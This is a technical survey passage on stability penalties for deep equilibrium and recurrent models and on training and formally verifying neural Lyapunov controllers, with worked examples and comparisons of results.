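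For deep equilibrium models, though, the exact condition $\rho < 1$ is stricter than necessary. The map $z \mapsto -2z + 3$ has a fixed point at 1, where its slope is $-2$. Applying the map repeatedly from 1.1 gives 0.8, 1.4, 0.2 and so on, moving further from 1 each time, but Newton's method finds the fixed point in one step. Bai and colleagues use solvers that, like Newton's method, can find such fixed points. They do not require $\rho < 1$, because this might limit what the model can represent. Instead, they add a penalty that makes the fixed points easier to find.

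The Jacobian $J$ of Bai and colleagues' language model has about 110,000 rows and columns for each text sequence. The power method estimates its spectral radius $\rho$ without storing the matrix, by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by $J$ and measuring how fast it grows. Each multiplication requires a pass through the layer, and using the estimate in a training loss would also require backpropagating through every multiplication. Bai and colleagues consider this too much computation for training but use the method as an occasional check.

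### A bound from one random vector

Two norms of the Jacobian bound its spectral radius from above. The largest singular value $\sigma(J)$ is the greatest factor by which $J$ can stretch any vector in one step. The Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. They satisfy

$$\rho(J) \;\le\; \sigma(J) \;\le\; \|J\|_F .$$

The left inequality holds because an eigenvector $v$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfies $Jv = \lambda v$, so $J$ stretches $v$ by $|\lambda|$, which is at most the largest stretch possible. The right inequality holds because $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared singular values, which is at least as large as the largest of them. So $\|J\|_F - 1$ is an upper-bound surrogate for the violation $\rho(J) - 1$, and a Frobenius norm below 1 proves stability.

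The Frobenius norm is also easy to estimate without forming the matrix. Draw a vector $\varepsilon$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ is then 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon^\top J\|_2^2 \;=\; \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j]\,(JJ^\top)_{ij} \;=\; \sum_i (JJ^\top)_{ii} \;=\; \|J\|_F^2 .$$

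This is the Hutchinson estimator. Software computes $\varepsilon^\top J$ in one backward pass through the layer. Bai and colleagues add the estimate to the ordinary loss, divided by the number of dimensions $d$:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \gamma\, \frac{\|\varepsilon^\top J\|_2^2}{d},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A single draw can be far from the average. Suppose $J$ has one singular value of 4, the others are zero, and the entries of $\varepsilon$ follow a normal distribution. The true squared norm is 16, but about 20% of draws give an estimate below 1. These errors partly cancel in training, because each step averages over a batch and there are many steps. Bai and colleagues needed only one or two random vectors. A developer who wants to use this estimate to accept or reject a finished model should average over many more.

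### What the penalties miss

Before Bai and colleagues, Linsley, Ashok and colleagues (2020) had proposed a different penalty in *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models*. They wanted to keep the largest singular value below 1 in networks that process an image over many repeated steps. Their penalty adds up each column of the Jacobian and charges for any sum above a chosen limit $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

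$$\big\|\max(0,\ \mathbf{1}^\top J - \lambda)\big\|_2 ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. If every entry of $J$ is positive or zero, the largest column sum really is an upper bound on the spectral radius. With mixed signs, entries can cancel. Bai and colleagues give the counterexample

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both columns sum to zero, so the penalty is zero, but $J$ turns the deviation $(1, -1)$ into $(4, -4)$ and multiplies it by 4 at every further step. Linsley and colleagues describe their penalty as an approximate upper bound on the spectral radius, but here it does not detect the instability. It is also zero for $-4I$, because it does not penalise negative column sums.

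The Hutchinson estimator would compute the column sums if $\varepsilon$ were always the vector of ones. With random signs, $\varepsilon^\top J$ in the counterexample is zero when the signs are equal, and $(4, -4)$ or $(-4, 4)$, with squared length 32, when they differ. The two cases are equally likely, so the average squared length is 16, which is the correct squared norm. Drawing a new random vector each time therefore lets the penalty detect this Jacobian on average, without further computation.

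The column-sum penalty nevertheless worked well in the models Linsley and colleagues designed it for. They trained a recurrent network to trace a winding contour and scored the overlap between the predicted and true contours (1 is perfect). With a memory-saving training method that relies on convergence, the network scored 0.71 without the penalty and 0.95 with it. Its state also hardly changed when they ran it for 40 steps instead of the 20 it was trained on. Bai and colleagues found that the same penalty did not help deep equilibrium models, which they attribute to the cancellation. So a proxy that tracks the violation in one architecture may not track it in another.

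The Frobenius norm detects every failure, but it produces many false alarms in high dimensions. The table below compares the surrogates on four matrices, using Linsley and colleagues' value of $\lambda = 0.9$ for the column-sum penalty.

| Matrix | Spectral radius | Column-sum penalty | Frobenius norm | Squared norm divided by $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}$ | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
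| 0.9 times the 100-dimensional identity | 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 0.81 |
| Diagonal, with one entry of 4 and 99 zeros | 4 | 3.1 | 4 | 0.16 |
| $\begin{pmatrix}0.5&100\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$ | 0.5 | 99.6 | 100 | 5,000 |

The scaled identity shrinks every deviation by a tenth at each step, but its Frobenius norm is 9 because the norm combines all 100 singular values, each of which is only 0.9. In 110,000 dimensions the same map would have a norm of about 298. To bring that norm below 1, training would have to reduce the typical singular value to about 0.003, and the layer's output would then barely depend on its previous state.

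Dividing the squared norm by $d$ solves this problem, since the scaled identity then gives 0.81 in any number of dimensions. But the result is only the average squared singular value, which can be small even when the fixed point is unstable. With one eigenvalue of 4 and the other 99 at zero, it is $16/100 = 0.16$, and in 110,000 dimensions it would be 0.00015. For gradient descent, the division only rescales $\gamma$. When the divided value is used to check stability, however, being below 1 is not enough, because the bound proves stability only below $1/d$, or about 0.000009 for the language model.

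*Transient growth* makes the last matrix in the table a less clear false alarm. Its spectral radius is 0.5, so every deviation eventually dies out. But its powers are

$$J^t = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5^t & 100\,t\,0.5^{\,t-1} \\ 0 & 0.5^t \end{pmatrix},$$

so the deviation $(0, 1)$ grows to a length of 100 after one step, is still about 50 after four steps, and falls below its original size only at the twelfth. In a nonlinear model, a deviation that grows a hundredfold may reach a region where the Jacobian is different, and never return. The gradient suffers too, since $(I-J)^{-1}$ has an entry of 400. The stability is also fragile: changing the zero in the lower left corner to 0.0025 raises the spectral radius to 1. The norm is wrong about whether small deviations converge, but right that the model is dangerously sensitive.

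Some developers penalise the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest, which measures how much the matrix can magnify relative errors. *(Almost) Smooth Sailing* (2024) notes that the condition number is unsuitable for gradient descent, replaces it with a penalty that is differentiable almost everywhere, and tests that penalty on handwritten digits with added noise. However, conditioning does not determine stability. The matrix $4I$ has the best possible condition number, 1, but is unstable because its spectral radius is 4. A diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.001 is stable, even though its condition number is 900.

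### What the penalty achieved in practice

Bai and colleagues tested the Frobenius penalty on a language model for WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and on image classifiers. They measured language models by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better, and counted how often the solver evaluated the layer:

| Task | Without the penalty | Without the penalty, solver stopped early | With the penalty |
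|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 24.0 in 30 steps | 29.2 in 12 steps | 24.9 in 12 steps |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 93.6% in 17 steps | 89.1% in 6 steps | 93.1% in 6 steps |
| ImageNet, smaller model | 75.4% in 27 steps | not reported | 74.5% in 14 steps |
| ImageNet, larger model | 77.5% in 30 steps | not reported | 76.8% in 15 steps |

The penalty cut the number of solver steps by half or more but made predictions slightly worse. Training the language model took 1.5 times as long as training a comparable conventional network, down from 3.1 times without the penalty. When Bai and colleagues moved the normalisation step inside the layer, training diverged without the penalty but reached a perplexity of 24.5 with it. Allowing fewer solver steps during training was no substitute for the penalty, since perplexity rose to 26.0 with 20 steps and training diverged with 15.

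Because the loss does not bound the spectral radius at the values it reaches in practice, Bai and colleagues measured the radius directly, using the power method on validation data during the first 100,000 training steps of the language model. The penalty kept the average spectral radius under control. In a model trained without it and with too few solver steps, the radius exploded, and the perplexity soon did too. This is good evidence that the penalty acts on the spectral radius as intended. However, an average over validation inputs can hide a few unstable ones.

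The strength of the penalty needs tuning. On CIFAR-10, a model with $\gamma = 0.1$ reached 82.4% accuracy after one solver step and 92.9% after six. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the figures were 85.8% and 93.1%, and with $\gamma = 1.2$ they fell to 84.4% and 92.7%. Bai and colleagues explain that the ordinary loss on the training images is close to zero late in training, so a strong penalty dominates. To limit this effect, they apply the penalty at only a random share of training steps, 5% for CIFAR-10 and 35% for the language model, and raise its strength over time on the larger tasks.

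They also say that the penalty "does not fundamentally solve the growing instability problem, but only empirically alleviates it". With a fixed $\gamma$, the Jacobian norm still grew throughout training, only more slowly. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared weights, was worse. With it, the language model diverged after about 50,000 steps, probably because the Jacobian also depends on nonlinear parts of the layer that weight decay doesn't control.

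Some tasks also need many steps. If each output of a layer depends only on a 5-by-5 patch of the image, information travels two pixels per step, or twelve pixels in six steps. A penalty strong enough to force convergence in six steps would prevent the model from combining information from distant parts of an image 1,024 pixels wide.

### Stability by construction

Instead of penalising instability, a developer can choose an architecture that rules it out for every setting of the parameters. Winston and Kolter proposed such a design in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (2020). For a layer of the form $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wz + Ux + b)$, they require

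$$v^\top (I - W)\, v \;\ge\; m\,\|v\|_2^2 \quad \text{for every vector } v,$$

with a margin $m > 0$. This guarantees exactly one fixed point for every input. To enforce it, they write the weight matrix as

$$W = (1-m)I - A^\top A + B - B^\top .$$

Substituting this into the condition gives $m\|v\|_2^2 + \|Av\|_2^2$ on the left, because the two $B$ terms cancel. Gradient descent can therefore change $A$ and $B$ freely without leaving the stable set. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) notes that every weight matrix with the required property has this form, so the formula excludes no acceptable $W$. If a later change to $W$, such as rounding, has a largest singular value below $m$, the condition still holds with a smaller margin.

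This condition does not imply a spectral radius below 1. For example, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-4z + 5)$ satisfies it and has its only fixed point at 1, where the slope is $-4$. Repeated application starting from 1.1 eventually alternates between 0 and 5. A damped update, which moves only a tenth of the way towards the new value each time, halves a small deviation from the fixed point at every step. Monotone networks rely on solvers that take damped steps like these. *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks* (Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues, 2021) restates a standard result that a damped iteration converges if its step size is below $m/L^2$, where $m$ and $L$ are the monotonicity and Lipschitz constants of the system it solves. The condition therefore guarantees a fixed point that a suitable solver will reach, but convergence can be slow if $L$ is large.

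In the comparison by Bai and colleagues, a monotone network reached 89.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 24 steps, while their penalised model reached 93.1% in six. The monotone network had a tenth as many parameters, so the constraint may not explain the whole gap. Bai and colleagues also object that these guarantees depend on particular layer designs, which makes them hard to apply to large models. However, *Memory-efficient model-based deep learning with convergence and robustness guarantees* (2022) extends the approach beyond simple layers by building a monotone operator from a convolutional network. It proves that, for its own iterative algorithm, the fixed point is unique exactly when the operator is monotone.

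A simpler guarantee comes from limiting the largest singular value of each layer. If no layer can stretch a vector, neither can the whole map. Chiche, Woiselle and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Long-Term Recurrent Video Super-Resolution*, tested this on networks that sharpen video by carrying information from frame to frame. They trained the networks on sequences of ten frames and tested them on four nearly still videos of up to 379 frames. The scores below measure similarity to the true high-resolution video in decibels, where higher is better:

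| Network | First 50 frames | Last 50 frames |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of earlier frames | 32.20 | 32.07 |
| Recurrent, unconstrained | 33.08 | 30.57 |
| Recurrent, soft constraint on every layer | 32.45 | 29.98 |
| Recurrent, hard constraint on every layer | 30.98 | 30.95 |
| Hard constraint on the recurrent part only | 32.80 | 32.62 |

The unconstrained network was the best of these at first, but later filled still objects with artefacts. The soft constraint, which allowed singular values of up to 2 and penalised a measure of the matrix's rank, doesn't guarantee stability, and the network still diverged. The hard constraint on every layer prevented divergence but blurred the image, because a map that never stretches anything can't amplify fine detail, as sharpening requires.

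The last network in the table avoids the conflict. Chiche and colleagues placed ordinary layers before and after a small recurrent part and constrained only that part, since errors can build up only where the output feeds back into the input. The network did slightly worse than a similar unconstrained one, scoring 26.90 against 27.46 on a standard benchmark of short videos.

### Penalties for long simulations

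The recurrent part is harder to separate when the whole model feeds back into itself. A neural network that simulates a fluid predicts the next state from the current one, then takes its own prediction as input, hundreds of times. Small errors grow or shrink according to the Jacobian of the whole network. Making the Jacobian small everywhere would stop errors from growing, but it would also erase sharp features such as shock fronts.

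Nie and Suzuki (2026), in *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability*, let the strength of the penalty vary across space. At each location $x$, a small auxiliary network chooses a tolerance $s(x)$, and the loss includes

$$\tfrac12\, e^{-s(x)}\,\|J(x)\|_F^2 + \tfrac12\, s(x),$$

where $J(x)$ is the local part of the Jacobian. They estimate the norm with one vector of random signs. A high tolerance weakens the penalty but costs something itself, so the network should raise it only where a large Jacobian is useful. If $s(x)$ always took its best value, $e^{s(x)}$ would equal $\|J(x)\|_F^2$ and the two terms would add up to $\tfrac12 + \ln \|J(x)\|_F$. The logarithm rises slowly, so large norms at a shock add little to the loss. But it also falls without limit as the norm approaches zero, so this penalty always rewards more damping in smooth regions.

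On Burgers' equation, a standard one-dimensional model of shock formation, the error after 200 steps from a starting state that develops a shock was 14.9% with the adaptive penalty, 20.3% with a uniform one, 25.0% with no constraint, and 30.3% with a hard limit on each layer's largest singular value. However, the adaptive penalty sometimes made one-step predictions worse. On test inputs with unusually fine detail, its one-step error was 16.2%, against 5.3% with no constraint. Comparing only one-step errors on these inputs would therefore favour the unconstrained model, even though its error was larger after 200 steps.

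For the flow past a cylinder, Nie and Suzuki trained on slower flows and tested on a faster one. Combining the penalty with training on five-step rollouts gave a relative error of 0.106 after 200 steps. Five-step rollouts alone gave 0.707, and ten-step rollouts gave 0.374 while using 65% more memory than the combined method. They did not report results for a uniform Jacobian penalty in this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from varying the penalty's strength across space.

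When used alone on this flow, the adaptive penalty damped the motion until it froze. Any penalty that shrinks the Jacobian carries this risk. Vortices break away periodically behind the cylinder, but a map that contracts every deviation sends all starting states to a single fixed state. For such systems, $\rho < 1$ is the wrong exact condition, because a model that met it could not reproduce the flow.

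Janvier and colleagues avoid this problem by penalising the difference between the learned Jacobian and the true one, so the model should amplify a deviation only where the real system does. Their networks learn the rate of change $F$ of a physical system. If the two Jacobians differ by at most $\epsilon$ everywhere, the Lipschitz constants of the learned and true rates also differ by at most $\epsilon$. When Janvier and colleagues know the system's equations, they estimate the difference between the Jacobians with ten random vectors at each state. When they have only recorded trajectories, they compare how the learned and true rates change from one recorded state to the next.

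For two bodies in orbit, a network trained on two-step rollouts had a test error of about $10^{15}$. The penalty reduced this to 0.010 when it used the known equations, slightly better than the 0.017 from training on five-step rollouts without a penalty. The version that used only recorded data had an error of 264, because a few trajectories still diverged. This version checks the Jacobian only along the direction the system was already moving, so it can miss growth in other directions, much as the column-sum penalty misses deviations that cancel in the sum.

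On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic model of a flame front, the order was reversed. The penalty using the known equations still gave an error of 850,000, while the penalty based on recorded data gave 3.59, close to the 2.91 from training on ten-step rollouts. Janvier and colleagues explain that this equation's true Jacobian is very large compared with a neural network's, which makes the penalty using the known equations harder to tune, although it is more informative.

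## Training controllers with sampled Lyapunov conditions

Jacobian penalties at a fixed point cover only small deviations from it. To guarantee that a drone recovers after a gust tips it far over, developers need a Lyapunov function for a whole region of states. Nobody has found a general way to construct one for nonlinear systems, so developers often train two neural networks together, a controller $\pi_\theta$ that chooses the action and a candidate Lyapunov function $V$, until $V$ falls at every step.

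### The sampled penalty

If $F$ maps a state and an action to the next state, the controlled system is $g(x) = F(x, \pi_\theta(x))$. With the equilibrium at $x = 0$, $V$ must satisfy $V(0) = 0$, and at every other state $x$ in a region $\mathcal{B}$ it must satisfy $V(x) > 0$ and the decrease condition $V(g(x)) - V(x) < 0$.

The usual surrogate draws $N$ states from $\mathcal{B}$ and averages the violations, with a margin $\delta \ge 0$:

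$$L = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \max\big(0,\ V(g(x_i)) - V(x_i) + \delta\big).$$

The gradient reaches both networks, so training can change both where the controller sends the state and the value of $V$ there. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) uses a continuous-time version called the Lyapunov risk. $V$ falls wherever $\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x) < 0$, where $f(x)$ is the rate of change of the state, so the penalty uses this product instead of the difference in $V$ between two steps. The Lyapunov risk also penalises negative values of $V$ and a nonzero $V(0)$.

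Many later methods make $V$ positive by design. One such form, which *Learning Neural Maximal Lyapunov Functions on SO(n)* (2026) describes, is

$$V(x) = \|\psi(x) - \psi(0)\| + \alpha\|x\|, \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

where $\psi$ is an ordinary network. The first term is never negative and the second is zero only at the equilibrium, so training has only the decrease condition left to enforce.

Training from a random controller often fails because the system is then unstable and no $V$ can decrease along its trajectories. Chang and colleagues start from a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller computed from a linear approximation of the system near the equilibrium. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) first train the controller to imitate this regulator, then train $V$ with the controller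 fixed, and finally train both together.

### What random samples miss

Suppose the next state is $g(x) = 0.5x + x^3$ and $V(x) = x^2$. The violation is

$$V(g(x)) - V(x) = x^2\big[(0.5 + x^2)^2 - 1\big],$$

which is negative exactly for nonzero $|x| < 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.707$. States further out never return: 0.8 goes to 0.912, then to 1.215, and so on.

On the interval from $-0.8$ to $0.8$, about 11.6% of states violate the condition. The worst violation is about 0.19, at the two ends, while the average penalty is only 0.0099. About 8.5% of the time, twenty uniform samples include no violating states, so the loss and its gradient are exactly zero. Violations become harder to find as fewer remain. On the interval from $-0.72$ to $0.72$, only 1.8% of states violate the condition, and twenty samples miss them all 70% of the time.

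Near the equilibrium, $V(g(x))$ and $V(x)$ both approach zero, so their difference does too. At $x = 0.001$, $V$ falls by less than a millionth. A fixed margin of $\delta = 0.001$ would therefore cause false alarms at every state within about 0.037 of the equilibrium. Real violations near the equilibrium can also be small. The map $1.05x - 10x^3$ pushes small deviations away from zero until they settle at about $\pm 0.071$, but with the same $V$, the violation between zero and those points never exceeds 0.00013. A margin proportional to $V$, such as $0.1\,V(x)$, removes the false alarms. For the original map $g$, it shrinks the range of accepted states only from $|x| < 0.707$ to $|x| < 0.670$.

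Verifiers often leave out a small ball around the equilibrium for the same reason. Ledesma Martin and Pauli point out that the proof then doesn't establish convergence to the equilibrium, although under further conditions it can show that the state ends up nearby. Leaving out the ball can also hide the fact that the supposed equilibrium isn't one. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found that the published code of Chang and colleagues forced a vehicle's steering to zero at the origin. The origin was therefore not an equilibrium, because following a circular path requires a constant turn.

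Trajectories can leave a region even if the Lyapunov condition holds at every state in it. For example, on the box $|x_1|, |x_2| \le 1$, the map $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (1.5\,x_2,\ 0)$ decreases $V = x_1^2 + 4x_2^2$ at every nonzero state. But it sends $(0, 1)$ to $(1.5, 0)$, which is outside the box, where the condition has not been checked.

Certifying only a sublevel set of $V$ avoids this problem. Ledesma Martin and Pauli take the ring of states outside the box that the system can reach from inside it in one step, and compute $c^*$, the smallest value of $V$ on that ring. A state in the box with $V(x) < c^*$ can't move into the ring, because $V$ would have to rise. Here $c^* = 1$, so the certified set is the ellipse $x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 < 1$, which fills 39% of the box.

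### The counterexample loop

To rely less on luck, developers look for violations deliberately and train on what they find:

1. Train the controller and $V$ on sampled states.
2. Search for states that violate the condition, either with PGD or with a verifier.
3. Add them to the training set and train again.
4. When the search finds nothing more, run a verifier on the whole region. If it returns a counterexample, go back to step 3.
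5. Compute the largest sublevel set that the proof covers.

This example runs the loop on the cubic map with a one-parameter controller, $g(x) = 0.5x + x^3 - kx$, starting at $k = 0$. A search over the interval from $-0.8$ to $0.8$ finds the violation of 0.19 at $x = 0.8$. Its derivative with respect to $k$ is $-2 \times 0.8 \times 0.912 \approx -1.46$, so one gradient step of size 0.1 on this state gives $k = 0.146$. The map is now $g(x) = x\,(0.354 + x^2)$. The factor in brackets lies between 0.354 and 0.994 on the whole interval, so every nonzero state moves closer to zero, which proves the condition and shows that no state leaves the interval. If the loop had instead tested twenty random states and none had violated the condition, $k$ would have stayed at zero.

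Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the condition holds, so the stopping rule matters. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) ends its counterexample stage once the violation rate is below 1% and the number of stored counterexamples has not grown for 100 iterations. According to the paper, this indicates that the condition holds over the vast majority of sampled states. The remaining states, fewer than 1% of those sampled, could still lie on trajectories that diverge.

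### Three kinds of verifier

Chang and colleagues verify with dReal, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether any numbers satisfy a logical formula. They give it the negated condition, "$x$ lies outside the small ball, and either $V(x) \le 0$ or $V$ does not fall at $x$". If dReal rules out such a state, the result is reliable. If it returns a state, that state may satisfy only a slightly altered formula, so it may be a false alarm. For two of their harder systems, Chang and colleagues relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical trouble, so those proofs establish a slightly weaker result.

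Mixed-integer programming suits ReLU networks because it can represent them exactly. But the system's dynamics usually include sines or products, which a solver for linear constraints can't handle directly. Ledesma Martin and Pauli divide the region into cells and enclose the dynamics in each cell between two linear functions. The solver then returns an upper bound on the violation in that cell, so it can report a violation where none exists. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) notes that both SMT and mixed-integer solvers either certify the region or return counterexamples, which is why they fit naturally into the training loop.

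Bound propagation with branch and bound works as it does for image classifiers, except that it computes linear bounds on the system's dynamics as well as the networks. Li and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN to bound the derivatives of $V$, which continuous-time conditions require, and compared it with dReal on the same systems.

| Verifier | Treatment of networks and physics | Reported times |
|---|---|---|
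| SMT solver (dReal) | Solves the nonlinear formula directly | 114 to 39,265 seconds with two state variables; no answer with four (Li and colleagues) |
| Mixed-integer programming | Exact for ReLU networks, linear limits on the physics in each cell | 73 to 359 seconds on average with two state variables, including training (Ledesma Martin and Pauli) |
| Bound propagation with branch and bound | Linear limits on both, splitting the states | 3 to 4 seconds with two state variables; 21 hours with four (Li and colleagues) |

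The mixed-integer times are for discrete-time conditions, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. Li and colleagues report a speed-up over dReal of 40 to 10,000 times, although the individual times give about 30 for one system. These speed-ups are all for systems with two state variables. With more variables the bounds become loose, because the continuous-time condition multiplies the derivatives of $V$ by the dynamics, and linear bounds approximate products poorly.

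### Training on bounds over boxes

A model that survives every search can still take hours to verify, because training on counterexamples does nothing to make the verifier's bounds tight. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on the bounds themselves. They measure the violation at a state as

$$v(x) = \min\Big\{\rho - V(x),\ \ \max\big(0,\ V(g(x)) - (1-\kappa)V(x)\big) + E(x)\Big\},$$

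where $E(x)$ is how far the next state lies outside the box $\mathcal{B}$, added up over the coordinates. If $V(x) \ge \rho$, the state is outside the set to be certified and the first term makes the violation zero or negative. If $V(x) < \rho$, the violation is zero only if $V$ falls by the required share and the next state stays in the box.

Their method, CT-BaB, divides $\mathcal{B}$ into smaller boxes and computes an upper bound on $v$ over each one. The loss averages the positive parts of these bounds, plus a small margin and a lightly weighted term for violations that PGD finds. After every pass over the data, CT-BaB halves each box that has a positive bound, along the dimension that lowers the loss most. Averaging is harmless here, unlike with sampled states, because the boxes cover all of $\mathcal{B}$, so a zero loss on the bounds would prove the condition everywhere in it.

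Some boxes are still unproved when training ends. For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million during training, and 95.6% of them had a proof at the end. Shi and colleagues then pass the boxes to α,β-CROWN, which splits them further and completed the proof for every system they tested. They compare their results with those of a method from *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), which trains on counterexamples. The table gives the volume of the certified region, the verification time, and the total time including training.

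| System (state variables) | Counterexample training | CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum (2) | 239; 33 s; 8.9 min | 505; 1.8 s; 1.7 min |
| Path tracking (2) | 18.3; 39 s; 13.1 min | 20.8; 3.0 s; 3.4 min |
| Planar quadrotor (6) | 3.29; 1.1 h; 1.24 h | 54.4; 49 s; 1.51 h |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar (8) | $6.7 \times 10^{-9}$; 8.9 h; 9.02 h | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$; 0.8 h; 2.8 h |

In the last row, the controller receives only distance readings, so the state also includes the errors of a network that estimates position and speed. CT-BaB's region there is 164 times larger than the baseline's. α,β-CROWN had not finished after twelve hours when the boxes were not passed on to it. On the six-variable quadrotor, the extra training time exceeds the time saved in verification.

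The certified regions are still small for systems with many variables. They fill about 88% of the box for the pendulum but only 1% for the six-variable quadrotor and 0.1% for the eight-variable one. This is partly because even the largest ellipsoid that fits inside a box fills only 8% of it in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight.

A loss that only penalises violations can be lowered by shrinking the certified region to almost nothing, because states where $V(x)$ exceeds $\rho$ don't have to meet the condition. Shi and colleagues therefore add a penalty that lowers $V$ at random states whenever too few of them fall inside the sublevel set. Chang and colleagues similarly adjust how fast $V$ rises with distance from the equilibrium. Developers should report the size of the certified region, because a tiny region is easy to certify.

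### Sampling with Zubov's equation

Training works best on states just inside and just outside the region of attraction, but its boundary is unknown at the start. Random sampling rarely finds these states in high dimensions. For a cart balancing a pole, a system with four state variables, Li and colleagues found that the final region filled less than 1% of the training box.

They find the boundary with a theorem by Vladimir Zubov, which describes a Lyapunov function $W$ that is 0 at the equilibrium and approaches 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction. Let $\phi(t, x)$ be the state at time $t$ after starting from $x$. One such function is

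$$W(x) = \tanh\Big(a \int_0^\infty \|\phi(t,x)\|^p\, dt\Big), \qquad a > 0.$$

The integral adds up the state's distance from the equilibrium, raised to a power $p$, over all future time. If the state converges quickly enough, the integral is finite and $W < 1$. If it never converges, the integral is infinite and $W = 1$. $W$ also satisfies Zubov's equation,

$$\nabla W(x) \cdot f(x) = -a\,\big(1 - W(x)^2\big)\,\|x\|^p ,$$

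which training can enforce at any state without simulating the future.

For the system $dx/dt = -x + x^3$, trajectories that start between $-1$ and 1 converge to zero, and those that start beyond $\pm 1$ diverge. With $a = 1$ and $p = 2$, the integral is $-\tfrac12 \ln(1 - x^2)$, which gives $W(x) = x^2/(2 - x^2)$. This equals 1 exactly at $x = \pm 1$. The function $x^2$ also decreases along every trajectory that starts between $-1$ and 1, but its formula does not show where this region ends.

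Li and colleagues train in two stages, the second of which is the counterexample loop. In the first, they use gradient steps to find one batch of states where the learned function is below a threshold near 1, and another where it is as close to 1 as possible. They penalise errors in Zubov's equation and compare the learned values with short simulations, which can be as brief as 0.01 seconds because the learned function estimates the rest of the integral. They start with a small training box and repeatedly enlarge it to include the furthest points that converging trajectories reach.

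The final check covers the band $c_1 \le V(x) \le c_2$ and requires that no trajectory crosses the edge of the box. Passing it proves that every trajectory starting with $V(x)$ below $c_2$ enters the set where $V(x)$ is below $c_1$ in finite time and stays there. In the formally verified examples, this inner set occupied less than 0.1% of the region. If the verifier finds a counterexample near either limit, it adjusts that limit and continues, because the pieces already proved remain valid.

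| System | State variables | Region compared with the best baseline | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four planar systems, two of them with two torque limits | 2 | 2.3 to 6 times larger | Formal proof |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 330 times larger | Formal proof |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 380 times larger | PGD search |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 150,000 times larger | PGD search |
| Ducted fan | 6 | No baseline | PGD search |
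| Full quadrotor | 12 | No baseline | Simulated trajectories |

Li and colleagues report an improvement of 5 to 150,000 times, but the upper figure rests on a search that found no counterexample, which doesn't prove that none exists. The largest gain with a proof of convergence is 330 times. For the planar quadrotor, they proved only that trajectories can't leave a smaller sublevel set, and that proof took 58 hours. The baselines also treat time as discrete and work in fixed boxes. The pendulum's box has an area of 576, so no baseline could have matched the new region's area of 2,947.

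In their ablation on the cart and pole, every sampled trajectory converged after the first stage alone, but PGD still found violations in every training run. Convergence in simulation is therefore weak evidence that the Lyapunov conditions hold. Counterexample training alone never passed the trajectory test, and neither did the two stages with random sampling. The full method passed all three checks in every run. For the 12-variable quadrotor, more than a million sampled trajectories converged, but longer PGD searches often still found violations, so that controller has no certificate.

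Earlier Zubov methods assumed exponential stability near the equilibrium, meaning small deviations shrink at least as fast as some decaying exponential. The system $dx/dt = -x^3$ converges more slowly than that, and its linear approximation, $dx/dt = 0$, cannot be used to determine whether it converges. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) removes the assumption for systems whose leading terms near the equilibrium are stable by themselves. It builds the network around a Lyapunov function already certified for those terms.

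### Structured and Lipschitz Lyapunov networks

A developer can also restrict the shape of $V$ so that its sublevel sets are rounder and the verifier has less to check. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compare several designs, including a Polyak-Łojasiewicz network (PLNet), which has the form

$$V(x) = \tfrac12\,\|G(x) - G(0)\|_2^2 .$$

The network $G$ scales every distance by a factor between $\mu$ and $\nu$, so $V(x)$ lies between $\tfrac12\mu^2\|x\|_2^2$ and $\tfrac12\nu^2\|x\|_2^2$. The sublevel set $\{V \le c\}$ therefore contains a ball of radius $\sqrt{2c}/\nu$ and fits inside one of radius $\sqrt{2c}/\mu$. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\nu = 2$, the outer radius is four times the inner one, which rules out long, thin sets that reach the edge of the box while $c$ is still small.

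After certifying the training box, Ledesma Martin and Pauli verify one ring after another around it, without retraining, until a ring fails. The average certified areas over five runs, before and after this expansion, were:

| Lyapunov function | Inverted pendulum | Path tracking |
|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132, then 821 | 13.6, then 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60, then 324 | 12.1, then 55.8 |
| Ordinary ReLU network | 40, then 194 | 9.8, then 16.0 |

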